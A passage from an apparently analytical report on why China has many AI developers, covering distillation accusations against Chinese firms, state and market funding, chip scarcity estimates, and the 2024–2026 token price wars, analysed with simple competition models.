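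The effect of open releases may become easier to test. Gordon reports that Alibaba and Zhipu have released some recent models in closed form, at least at first. If other leaders do the same and weaker companies then fall behind, that would suggest open releases had been letting the weaker companies keep up.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

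In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, Just Security reports. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from Claude. In June, according to a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June.

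| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Rough amount of text in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 220 billion |

The last column is based on Epoch AI's estimate that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange, and on the assumption that the other companies' exchanges were equally long.

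Anthropic says it identified the three companies in February from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It claims to have traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these companies and cites the campaigns as an argument for export controls. The post contains no reply from the three companies, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Even if every accusation is correct, current American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at this scale, as Osmonbekov (2026) points out.

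According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability to smaller models. By that measure, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba obtained plenty of tokens and DeepSeek obtained rather few, although DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and even short grades can be useful. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its computing power, which is still less than the tenfold gap between many Chinese companies and the frontier. A follower also needs engineers who can run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because copied answers teach a model only part of what it needs for long tasks.

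Distilled models often do well on popular tests and worse on tasks that depend on broad knowledge. The October results from Artificial Analysis show a similar pattern, with Kimi K3.1 Pro furthest behind on expert questions. But a developer with less computing power would probably produce a model with the same weakness even without distillation.

The companies that copied most don't seem to have gained most, as they should have if distillation mattered more than researchers. MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek, yet in November it ranked in the middle of the Chinese field on SuperCLUE, while DeepSeek ranked second. Zhipu, which Anthropic named in neither of its accusations, came third among Chinese developers. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic could count only what it detected and the companies could have used other American models too. Distillation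 has probably helped some developers stay within a generous cut-off, but it explains little about which of them lead.

### Money from provinces, companies and shareholders

*Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) reports that more than thirty provincial governments fund AI companies of their own choosing, sometimes in other provinces. Anhui's development plan cites competition with other regions as a reason for its spending. Two provinces will each pay to keep one of two similar start-ups that a single national investor might have merged.

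But the leading companies are much more geographically concentrated than the money. Wu and colleagues looked at six of them and found that 93 per cent of the postings with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai. Tencent, which was not among the six, is in Shenzhen. If provincial money were enough to create a leading company, more than a few provinces should have one. These cities also have some of the country's best universities, so the companies' success could as easily reflect talent.

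State funding varies considerably between companies. Zhipu has raised money from state entities, and WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's Chinese operating company to government bodies. But Meinhardt and colleagues write that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, so a company can evidently become a contender without the state as an investor.

Large technology companies can fund their own models with money from their other businesses. ByteDance budgeted 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for AI in 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have also invested in Moonshot and Zhipu, which compete with them. These investments partly make up for China's shortage of venture capital. Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026, while Moonshot raised $3.5 billion that summer in a round that investors were eager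 to join.

The stock market has become another source of funding. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by April their shares had risen by more than 570 and 470 per cent, although both were losing money. A higher share price brings in cash only if the company sells more shares, but it makes the next sale easier and encourages investors in similar companies. Moonshot's valuation rose from $10 billion in January to $35 billion by the end of July.

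If this explanation is right, then for a given supply of researchers, companies should leave when money runs short and stay when it returns. The record fits this quite well. China's pool of researchers was growing quickly when 01.AI and Baichuan withdrew, apparently because of the cost. After investors returned in 2026, the remaining start-ups stayed in. But the new money hasn't yet produced a new contender, so funding seems to do more to keep existing contenders in the field than to bring in new ones.

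### A home market without the leading American services

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) describes a video creator in Chengdu who considers Claude better at complex programming but keeps losing access to it. Most people won't go to that trouble, so they use a Chinese assistant. Foreign companies also need local suppliers, as Apple does with Qwen. A Chinese developer some way behind the frontier can therefore find customers who might otherwise have bought an American product.

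If protection from American competition helps explain the crowded field, letting American companies sell freely in China should take customers from the weakest Chinese developers and push some out of the market, even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Nobody has tried this, but sales abroad offer partial evidence because Chinese companies compete with American ones there. According to Wu and colleagues, MiniMax earned 73 per cent of its 2025 revenue outside China, while Zhipu earned only 9.8 per cent. MiniMax therefore doesn't depend mainly on a protected market, though Zhipu might.

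Developers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, can choose between Chinese and American ones. Liu reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in August 2026 were Chinese. But Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. Price helps explain why their share of spending was lower than their share of use. Zhipu charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, while Anthropic charged $10 for Claude Sonnet 5. If China's market opened, Chinese developers would probably keep much of the cheaper work but lose more of the best-paid work.

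The absence of American services is a good reason for China to have its own developers, but it doesn't explain why the country has about ten rather than two. ByteDance could in principle have taken most of the market. Companies such as Xiaomi and Meituan could have used Qwen or Doubao, but perhaps built their own models to avoid depending on another large Chinese technology company.

### How scarce chips are

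The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. Money was less of a constraint for him than for most founders because his hedge fund financed DeepSeek.

A leaked transcript of Liang's remarks to investors in July 2026 suggests that DeepSeek still has to use its chips sparingly. He reportedly said that it had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B series. Cunningham considers that ratio fair for running models, but he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips when training a frontier model. DeepSeek's 16,000 chips would then match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their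 most important training runs.

Other laboratory heads have been gloomy too. Epoch AI reports that Zhipu's Tang Jie said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. At the AGI-Next summit at Tsinghua University, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years below 20 per cent, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. These people have some reason to blame chips, because that is more comfortable than blaming their own research, but the national figures support them.

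ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 14 per cent of the world's total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Of the 2.8 million, about 900,000 came from Chinese manufacturers, about 450,000 each from legal imports and smuggling, and about a million are in data centres abroad. A second ChinaTalk article reached the same total by estimating how much work the chips do, but its estimate rests on a guess that 20 per cent of them are busy at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million if the share were 10 per cent and 1.9 million if it were 30 per cent, so the agreement between the two articles is weaker evidence than it looks.

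Figures for individual companies are incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) so far covers only American developers. The available Chinese figures measure different things, so only very large differences between them are informative.

| Company | Indication of its computing resources |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | $23 billion budget for AI in 2026 |
| Alibaba | $17 billion of capital spending in 2025, for all purposes |
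| Tencent | $11.6 billion of capital spending in 2025, for all purposes |
| Meituan | Over 50,000 Chinese-made chips to train LongCat 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | About 16,000 Huawei chips, plus an unknown number from Nvidia |
| Zhipu | $216 million of computing for research in the year to June 2025 |
| MiniMax | $141 million of computing for research in the year to September 2025 |

The figures for ByteDance come from Caixin Global, for Alibaba and Tencent from Gordon, for Meituan and DeepSeek from Cunningham, and for Zhipu and MiniMax from Denain and Wu.

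Large companies also have advantages in access to computing power. Start-ups can rent it from Alibaba and ByteDance, but this gives two of their competitors some influence over how much they get. Several start-ups are now planning their own data centres. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting.

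### Whether the shortage keeps the field crowded

A shortage can reduce the number of companies at the frontier and still leave room for many just behind it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 can illustrate this with a rough calculation. Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, if Moonshot used as much text as Meituan did for LongCat. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and training typically uses perhaps 30 per cent of that. The run would therefore take about 22 million chip-hours. If the final run is a fifth of all the work, the whole programme would need about 112 million chip-hours, or 13,000 H100s running for a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $225 million, close to what Zhipu spent on computing for research in a year.

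Ten such programmes would need about 130,000 H100s, less than 5 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for the country. If reaching the frontier takes ten times as many, ten companies would need 1.3 million, or nearly half the estimated total. They couldn't get that many in practice, because companies need many chips to serve users, and developers can't easily combine chips from different manufacturers in one cluster. So China probably has enough chips for about ten companies at the level of Kimi K3 but far too few for ten at the American frontier.

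The shortage may also stop the leading Chinese companies from pulling away, but this is harder to establish. Suppose a model's score rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in computing power. A company with 500,000 chips would then lead one with 20,000 by 14 points. If both lost half their chips, the gap would still be 14 points, because it depends only on the ratio between them. But if a shortage limited the larger company to 50,000 chips and the smaller one kept its 20,000, the gap would shrink to four points. A shortage therefore keeps the field crowded only if the leading companies lose a larger share of their chips than the others do.

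There is some evidence that the shortage of advanced chips keeps the field crowded by holding back the richest companies. ByteDance can afford far more of these chips than it can legally import. But it can also rent them abroad on a scale that start-ups can't match, so the shortage may hurt smaller companies just as much.

Chip scarcity may help followers more clearly by pushing laboratories to develop new methods, provided they share them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the fear of losing access to chips prompted Chinese laboratories to innovate. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits open release with keeping these laboratories close to the frontier despite limited computing power.

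Within China, the ranking of companies' models doesn't follow their resources. ByteDance has one of the largest budgets but a mid-ranked model, while Moonshot and DeepSeek lead with much less. This fits premise 2, which implies that stronger teams should win even with fewer chips. But ByteDance also uses a great many chips to serve Doubao's users, which leaves fewer for training. The United States has far more chips than China and is ahead. Researchers may therefore matter more for which Chinese company leads, and chips more for how far that company is from the frontier.

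### The comparison with the United States

More NeurIPS authors work in China than in the United States, but American laboratories probably employ more of the very best researchers, though the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI expects the laboratories with the most computing power to have the best talent, partly because they can pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still pay about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. If American laboratories do have more elite researchers, and the supply of such researchers determines the number of contenders, the United States should have clearly more contenders than China.

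| Way of counting | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at or very near the frontier in late 2026 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Companies tied for first on Chatbot Arena, December 2025 | 4 | 4 |
| Large developers with a serious base model | at least 5 | about 10 |

The three American companies in the first row are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meinhardt and colleagues report the ties in the second row, which include the American company xAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu. The third row uses the five American developers, including Meta, that Epoch AI considers to have the most computing power.

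The United States has no more contenders than China on the middle count and fewer on the generous one. This is strong evidence against the claim that the supply of elite researchers alone determines the number of contenders. Bigger American laboratories could explain the counts, but the number of contenders would then depend on money and chips as well as researchers. For example, if the United States had 600 elite researchers in four teams of 150, and China had 200 in four teams of 50, both would have four contenders. A laboratory can usefully employ 150 such people only if it has the money to pay them and enough chips for their work.

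On the strict count, the United States has more contenders, as the talent argument predicts. But it also has far more computing power. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. One estimate, cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, is that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry. We therefore can't tell from the strict count whether the United States has more contenders because of its researchers or its chips.

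The comparison between China and the United States is weaker than it looks, because companies in the two countries are partly doing different jobs. The leading American companies have to discover what works at the frontier, while a company close behind can copy some of the answers and needs fewer exceptional people. An American delivery company can buy access to Claude, so it has less reason than Meituan to train its own model. American investors have also put enormous sums into a few laboratories, which makes it expensive for anyone else to catch up.

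AI development in the two countries is also connected. Many researchers in American laboratories earned their first degrees in China, and Chinese developers learn from American models and papers. If American companies stopped publishing and restricted access to their best models, China might have fewer contenders even with the same researchers.

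## Price wars and what they show about the strength of competition

Low prices alone don't show that the number of companies matters, because two sellers can in theory drive prices down as far as ten can. Chinese developers have cut their prices so often since 2024 that people often take the price war as proof that China has too many developers. But prices rose sharply in 2026, although the main developers were nearly the same as before.

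### Why two sellers can be enough

Suppose two companies sell models that customers consider identical, and each spends 2 yuan on chips and electricity to process a million tokens. If both charge 10 yuan, they split the market evenly. If one drops its price to 9.90 yuan, it takes all the customers, so its sales double while its margin hardly changes. The other responds by charging 9.80 yuan, and they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 2 yuan. Below that, they would lose money on every request. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the French mathematician who described it in 1883. Adding more sellers wouldn't lower the price further, because it has already fallen to the marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request.

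The marginal cost doesn't include training, which costs the same whether the model then serves a thousand customers or a million. At a price of 2 yuan, neither company would recover any of that money. The American analyst Ben Thompson, whose column the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение summarises, also distinguishes between the cost of running a model, which grows with revenue, and research, which is a fixed cost. A price war between equals therefore produces losses, and the companies can continue only while somebody else pays for the research.

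Open-weight models add sellers without adding developers. Tencent's cloud business, for example, sells access to DeepSeek's models in competition with DeepSeek. Two platforms that run the same published model sell nearly identical products, as in the theory, though one may run the model nearly twice as fast as the other. One developer that publishes its weights can therefore start a price war among companies that have never trained a model.

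The number of sellers matters more if they can learn to stop undercutting each other. Suppose n equal sellers keep the price high and share a monthly profit of P, so each earns P/n. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of P for one month, after which they retaliate and everyone's profit falls to zero. Let d be the value today of one yuan of profit expected next month. Keeping the price high is then worth (P/n) / (1 − d), and undercutting is worth P, so sellers have reason to keep the price high only if

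d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a d of at least 0.5 to keep prices up without a formal agreement, and ten need at least 0.9. A company that sees a 15 per cent chance each month of losing its customers to a newer model would have a d of about 0.85, which is high enough for two sellers but too low for ten. Having more sellers can therefore make a price war more likely, although a price war can also happen with only two.

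### What stops prices from falling

A company gains nothing by undercutting a rival if it has no spare chips to serve the new customers. To add this limit to the example, suppose customers buy 120 − 10p trillion tokens a day when the price is p yuan per million. Serving a million tokens still costs 2 yuan. The table shows the price when every seller has enough chips for the whole market, and when the sellers have equal shares of chips that can serve only 60 trillion tokens a day in total.

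| Number of sellers | Price with ample chips | Price with scarce chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 yuan | 7 yuan |
| Two | 2 yuan | 6 yuan |
| Six | 2 yuan | 6 yuan |

Suppose there are two sellers, and scarce chips limit each to processing 30 trillion tokens a day. At 6 yuan per million tokens, customers want exactly 60 trillion, and each seller earns 120 million yuan a day above its serving costs. If one seller raised its price to 7 yuan, customers would want only 50 trillion tokens. The rival would still sell 30 trillion, leaving the first seller with 20 trillion and reducing its earnings to 100 million yuan. Neither seller would gain by cutting its price either, because each already sells all the tokens it can process.

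Going from one seller to two lowers the price in both columns, but going from two to six doesn't change it. The number of sellers would matter more at some levels of chip supply between those in the two columns. With chips for 80 trillion tokens, for instance, one of two large sellers could gain by raising its price, while one of six small ones couldn't.

Differences in quality also keep prices up. If customers get 10 yuan more value from a million tokens of the better model, its owner can charge almost 12 yuan while the rival charges 2. But customers care about the cost of a finished task, and some models use more tokens than others to finish the same task. Thompson notes that a token from Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs about a fifth as much as one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Kimi uses more of them, so the saving per task is smaller.

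Switching costs can raise or lower prices. A business that has built software around one model has to test everything again before it moves to another. If that costs the equivalent of 1 yuan per million tokens and rivals charge 2 yuan, its present supplier can charge up to 3 yuan without losing it. But sellers that expect to keep their customers have reason to win them with prices below cost, so switching costs can lead to deep discounts first and price increases later.

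Switching between Chinese models seems to be getting easier. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) describes AI Ping, a platform that compares providers' prices and helps developers choose and call their models. Jia Anya, who runs SenseTime's AI agent products, says in the same article that businesses are very sensitive to price increases of 20 to 30 per cent.

### The price cuts from 2024 to May 2026

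DeepSeek started the first price war in May 2024, when it released DeepSeek-V2 at one yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu responded within about two weeks. ByteDance charged 0.8 yuan for its main Doubao model, Alibaba cut the input price of one Qwen model by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free.

By August several Chinese companies had cut their API prices by more than 90 per cent, according to Gartner's *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云* (2024). Gartner expected the cuts to have very little short-term effect on businesses, because most were only beginning to use the technology. The price cuts nevertheless continued in December, when ByteDance introduced a model that interprets images, priced at 3 yuan per million tokens. The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024) presents this as an 85 per cent cut.

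The models in this first round had similar abilities, so price was the easiest way to attract developers. *Token价格分化，豆包加速商业化* (雷, 2026) explains that the round relied mainly on company money, free allowances and subsidies from parent groups. DeepSeek was partly an exception, because V2 had a new design that needed much less memory to serve each user.

In 2025 much of the competition for consumers was between free services. Baidu stopped charging for its Ernie chatbot that year, and DeepSeek's chatbot was also free. China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over* describes per-token prices falling by 90 per cent, then 95 per cent, and then to almost nothing. The Bertrand model can't explain a free service, because every request costs something to answer. A company that gives answers away must expect to earn money from those users later or in another part of its business. ByteDance, for example,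 can connect Doubao to its shopping, local services and advertising.

The changes in 2026 went in both directions.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March | Alibaba Cloud | Some AI computing services up by 5 to 34 per cent |
| March | Tencent Cloud | Core models up by more than 430 per cent |
| 22 May | DeepSeek | V4-Pro down by 75 per cent, with output at 6 yuan per million tokens |
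| 27 May | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 down by up to 99 per cent |
| June | Tencent | Hy-MT2-Pro down by nearly 70 per cent |
| June | MiniMax | M3 down by half |
| 23 June | ByteDance | Doubao 2.1 at twice the price of the previous version |
| 17 July | Moonshot | Kimi K3 output at 100 yuan, compared with 27 for K2.6 |
| 17 August | DeepSeek | V4-Pro output at 27 yuan in peak hours and 13.50 at other times |
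| September | DeepSeek | Lower output and cached-input prices with V4.1 Flash |

The Business Times reports the changes for March and for Doubao, and 雷 reports those for May. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports the other June cuts. *Kimi上去了 Anthropic换锚了？* (快科技, 2026) lists the Kimi prices, and Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* lists the August prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an article in the newsletter China Tech Bite adapted from LatePost's reporting, reports the September change.

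Semafor reports that DeepSeek's cut in May made an earlier discount permanent. Xiaomi cut its own prices within five days, which eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices* presents as a response to DeepSeek. The 99 per cent figure was the largest reduction for any version of the service, not the average. Xiaomi had charged more for longer inputs but switched to a single rate, so customers with very long inputs probably saved the most.

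Three days later Xiaomi published the engineering methods behind the price cut. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, a server can reuse stored results instead of computing them again. Xiaomi reported doing this for 93 per cent of such text. DeepSeek had also reduced the memory that V4 needed for long conversations. 雷 concludes that the main companies' price cuts in 2026 came largely from cheaper computation, though some still used subsidies. That makes these cuts easier to sustain than those of 2024, and weaker evidence of a destructive price war.

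### The increases of 2026

Zhipu has raised its API prices three times in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *周末優惠？ DeepSeek API平台23日起調整計費規則*. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said its prices rose by 83 per cent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while calls increased more than fourfold. Customers may have been willing to pay more for better models, or growth in AI agents may have more than made up for the calls lost when some customers left.

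DeepSeek's reversal is more surprising. Its 75 per cent cut brought V4-Pro's output price down to 6 yuan, which implies an original price of 24 yuan. In August, less than three months after making that cut permanent, it raised the peak price to 27 yuan. Even the off-peak price of 13.50 yuan is more than twice the price in May. The new prices are for the official version of V4-Pro, which is better at agent tasks than the preview, so customers were paying for a somewhat different product.

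The peak hours are from 9 am to noon and from 2 pm to 6 pm, and from 23 August DeepSeek charged the off-peak price all weekend. A customer who used the model evenly through the week would pay an average of about 16.30 yuan per million output tokens. Input prices rose more than the headline figures indicate. At peak times, the price per million tokens rose from 3 to 9 yuan for text that DeepSeek has to process from scratch, and from 0.025 to 0.30 yuan for text it can reuse. If DeepSeek could reuse 93 per cent of the text in a customer's requests, as in Xiaomi's figure, the average peak input price would almost quadruple, from about 0.23 to 0.91 yuan.

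劉 reports in *DeepSeek宣布大幅調升API售價 從低價競爭轉向商業化獲利* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that doubling the price would hardly change how many tokens customers used. That seems to contradict Jia's view that businesses are sensitive to much smaller increases. Both could be right, because a customer may tolerate a doubling from a very low price and still object to a 20 per cent increase for an expensive service.

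Kimi K3 was expensive from the start, at 20 yuan per million input tokens and 100 yuan per million output tokens. Huang Zhenxin of Moonshot argued that nobody should expect Chinese or open models to be cheap, and that a leading model could charge a price to match, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】月之暗面黃震昕否認Kimi K3「蒸餾」，談高定價指SOTA模型應有匹配價格* (2026). Demand was so high after the release that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new users to protect the service for paying customers, so it had little reason to undercut competitors.

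A high price doesn't necessarily mean a high profit. Zhou describes a test by Openzeka, a distributor of Nvidia chips, in which a server with eight B300 chips processed about 4.05 million input tokens and the same number of output tokens an hour. At a rental price of $8.99 per chip-hour, a million tokens of each would cost about $17.70. Moonshot charged 120 yuan for the same work, also between $17 and $18 at the summer's exchange rate. Moonshot probably runs Kimi K3 more cheaply than someone renting a single server, but on this evidence the model may be priced closer to its cost than DeepSeek's much cheaper models.

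Goldman Sachs compared the companies by blended price per million tokens: $2.30 for Kimi K3, $1.40 for Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, $0.90 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, $0.22 for MiniMax's M3 and $0.18 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Kimi cost almost 13 times as much as DeepSeek in July, before DeepSeek raised its prices. Customers wouldn't pay such different prices for products they considered nearly identical. The Bertrand model therefore doesn't fit the top of the Chinese market well, though it fits competition among cheaper models better.

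Better models can also put pressure on companies that don't compete on price. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell sharply after Kimi K3 came out, and The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* reports that Goldman Sachs attributed the drop partly to doubts about how long any Chinese company could keep its lead.

### What the average price measures

The most widely quoted evidence of an overall increase is an average that rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in the first eight months of 2026. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published the figures in an October report with two partner organisations. IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿，是 2025 年 12 月的近 4 倍* (2026) gives the report's title as 大模型词元服务性能监测报告（2026年）, or "Monitoring report on the performance of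 large-model token services".

CAICT adjusted the prices for different billing methods, but the average still mixes different models. Suppose it covered ten models that all cost 6.80 yuan. If a new model costing 73.40 yuan replaced one of them, the average would rise to 13.46 yuan even though no company had raised the price of an existing model. A similar change in the mix may partly explain the actual rise, which 聯合新聞網 reports that CAICT attributed to strong demand from businesses for flagship models, which use several times as much computing power as the simple models of the earlier price war.

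The 13.46 yuan figure is therefore poor evidence that customers pay twice as much for the same work. The 117.8 yuan average for foreign models has a similar problem. It covers typical models released since the start of 2026, so it may include more flagships than the Chinese average does.

Morgan Stanley found a smaller increase over a longer period. It calculated that the average output price across eight Chinese companies rose from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and the average input price from 3.3 to 4.9 yuan. These averages can also change when companies introduce new models. But they end before Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's August increase, so neither can account for the rise.

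Use grew along with prices. Customers in China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). If sellers had simply agreed to charge more, customers would normally have bought less. The rise in both suggests that demand grew faster than the companies' ability to serve it.

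### Revenues, losses and margins

As listed companies, Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts, and Gordon reports their results for 2025.

| Company | Revenue | Growth in revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 724 million yuan ($104.8 million) | 132 per cent | 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) |
| MiniMax | $79 million | 159 per cent | $250 million (adjusted) |

Zhipu lost about 6.5 times its revenue and MiniMax about 3.2 times. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable because MiniMax's adjusted figure leaves out some items. These losses aren't good evidence that either company sold tokens below the cost of serving them. Gordon attributes the growth in Zhipu's loss to research and development spending, which rose 45 per cent. Even if Zhipu had charged twice as much and kept all its customers, it would still have lost about 4 billion yuan.

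DeepSeek seems to earn a high margin on each request. Liang said in May that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the cost of its equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years and keeps earning at the same rate, it brings in six times what it cost, which gives a gross margin of 83.3 per cent before research, salaries and other overheads. Zhou cites a report by The Information that the actual margin was 82.9 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, before the August increase.

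The assumption of five years of steady earnings is generous, because new chips and models usually make old equipment less valuable. If earnings halved each year, the equipment would bring in about 2.3 times its cost, for a margin of 57 per cent. That would still be healthy, and far above the zero margin in the Bertrand model.

Other accounts of DeepSeek's prices are hard to reconcile with this. In Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), an unnamed industry insider said the prices were close to the cost of the electricity alone. A company that charged so little couldn't pay for its chips, let alone earn 82.9 per cent. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek高峰漲價 高盛：AI競爭回歸理性* (2026) reports Goldman Sachs as saying that competition had at times pushed the industry's prices so low that gross margins were zero or negative.

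Goldman's claim and DeepSeek's margin can both be true if DeepSeek's costs are unusually low. If DeepSeek could serve a million tokens for 1 yuan and its closest rival needed 6 yuan, DeepSeek could charge just under 6 yuan and keep about 83 per cent of its revenue as profit, while the rival could make no profit at that price. One provider told The Business Times that DeepSeek can afford its low prices because it keeps its chips busy and serves requests at large scale. DeepSeek's price cuts may therefore reflect a cost advantage more than pressure from many rivals.

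### How much the number of companies explains

The number of Chinese developers hardly changed between March and September 2026, while prices rose, fell and rose again. The number of developers therefore can't explain when prices changed, although it may have made each change larger.

A shortage of chips explains most of the price increases. The Business Times reports that prices for some memory chips had more than doubled and that suppliers had largely sold out for the coming year. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that server costs had more than doubled since January 2025 and that model prices would keep rising for one to two years. DeepSeek's higher peak price makes sense mainly for a company that is short of chips during the working day and has spare chips at night. A general shortage also explains why Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all announced increases within a few weeks in the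 spring, even if they had no agreement to do so.

Cheaper computation still matters despite the shortage. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, it said the new design needed a quarter as much of the fastest memory for stored text as the previous generation. It cut some prices at once but kept separate peak and off-peak rates. *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略* (欧阳 and 黄, 2026) describes a cycle in which lower costs lead to lower prices, more use and then still lower costs per token. A single seller could also gain from such a cycle, so falling prices don't by themselves show strong competition. The Wire China is more doubtful that growth will keep lowering costs in AI as it does in manufacturing, because customers keep asking for more demanding work.

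Subsidy probably matters most for consumer services and for the price cuts of 2024. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese providers were putting market share before profit, and that ByteDance had offered discounts of 99 per cent off prevailing prices. ByteDance can afford such discounts because its other businesses make money, and its ability to do so has little to do with how many rivals it has.

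The market for API access is also more concentrated than the list of developers suggests. IDC, a market research firm, estimates that ByteDance's cloud business handled more than 40 per cent of the tokens sold through APIs in 2025, and Alibaba's about 30 per cent. Their squared shares alone add up to about 0.25, so the effective number of competitors was less than four. A price war could easily have happened in such a market without the smaller developers.

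The large number of developers probably made deep price cuts more frequent. If each company had a 10 per cent chance in any month of finding a cheaper method or deciding to give up profit for market share, at least one of three companies would do so in 27 per cent of months, and at least one of ten in 65 per cent. The others would then have to respond or risk losing customers. It is also harder for a large group of companies with similar models to keep prices high. The government has acted against involution, the Chinese term for competition that uses up profit without improving the result, which suggests that officials consider this a real problem.

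Subsidy seems to explain most of the 2024 price cuts and cheaper computation most of the 2026 cuts, while scarce chips and better models explain most of the price increases. The large number of companies probably made the cuts faster and more frequent, but the price record is not a good way to measure that effect.

### Price cuts in the United States

American companies cut prices too, although they have fewer domestic rivals. In August 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 per cent and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, and in August it dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes this as a price war between the two companies.

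This supports the view that a price war doesn't need ten domestic developers, but it doesn't clearly show what two or three companies would do without other competitors. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese models. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI told the Los Angeles Times that the two would be making easy profits without Chinese open models, though his company sells such models and benefits from that argument. For customers who can choose between American and Chinese models, the number of competing sellers includes developers from both countries.

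OpenAI's largest cut was on its cheapest model, where Chinese products are the closest substitutes. The theory predicts this if similarity between products matters more than the number of American companies. Thompson offers another explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept prices high to pay for research and could safely cut them once they were serving many more requests. Prices for work that customers can't give to Chinese suppliers, such as sensitive government contracts, would be a better test. If OpenAI and Anthropic also cut those prices sharply, competition between a few American companies would be enough to explain the cuts.

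## Whether more contenders means more pressure to cut safety

Low prices are poor evidence that developers neglect safety, because a company can halve its price and still test a new model carefully. Prices could affect safety work indirectly, since a company that makes no profit on its sales has less to spend on testing. But supporting premise 4, that fewer contenders race less, requires an explanation of why the number of developers would matter and evidence of what developers have done.

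### The 2013 racing model

*Racing to the precipice* gives the reason in the form of a simple game.

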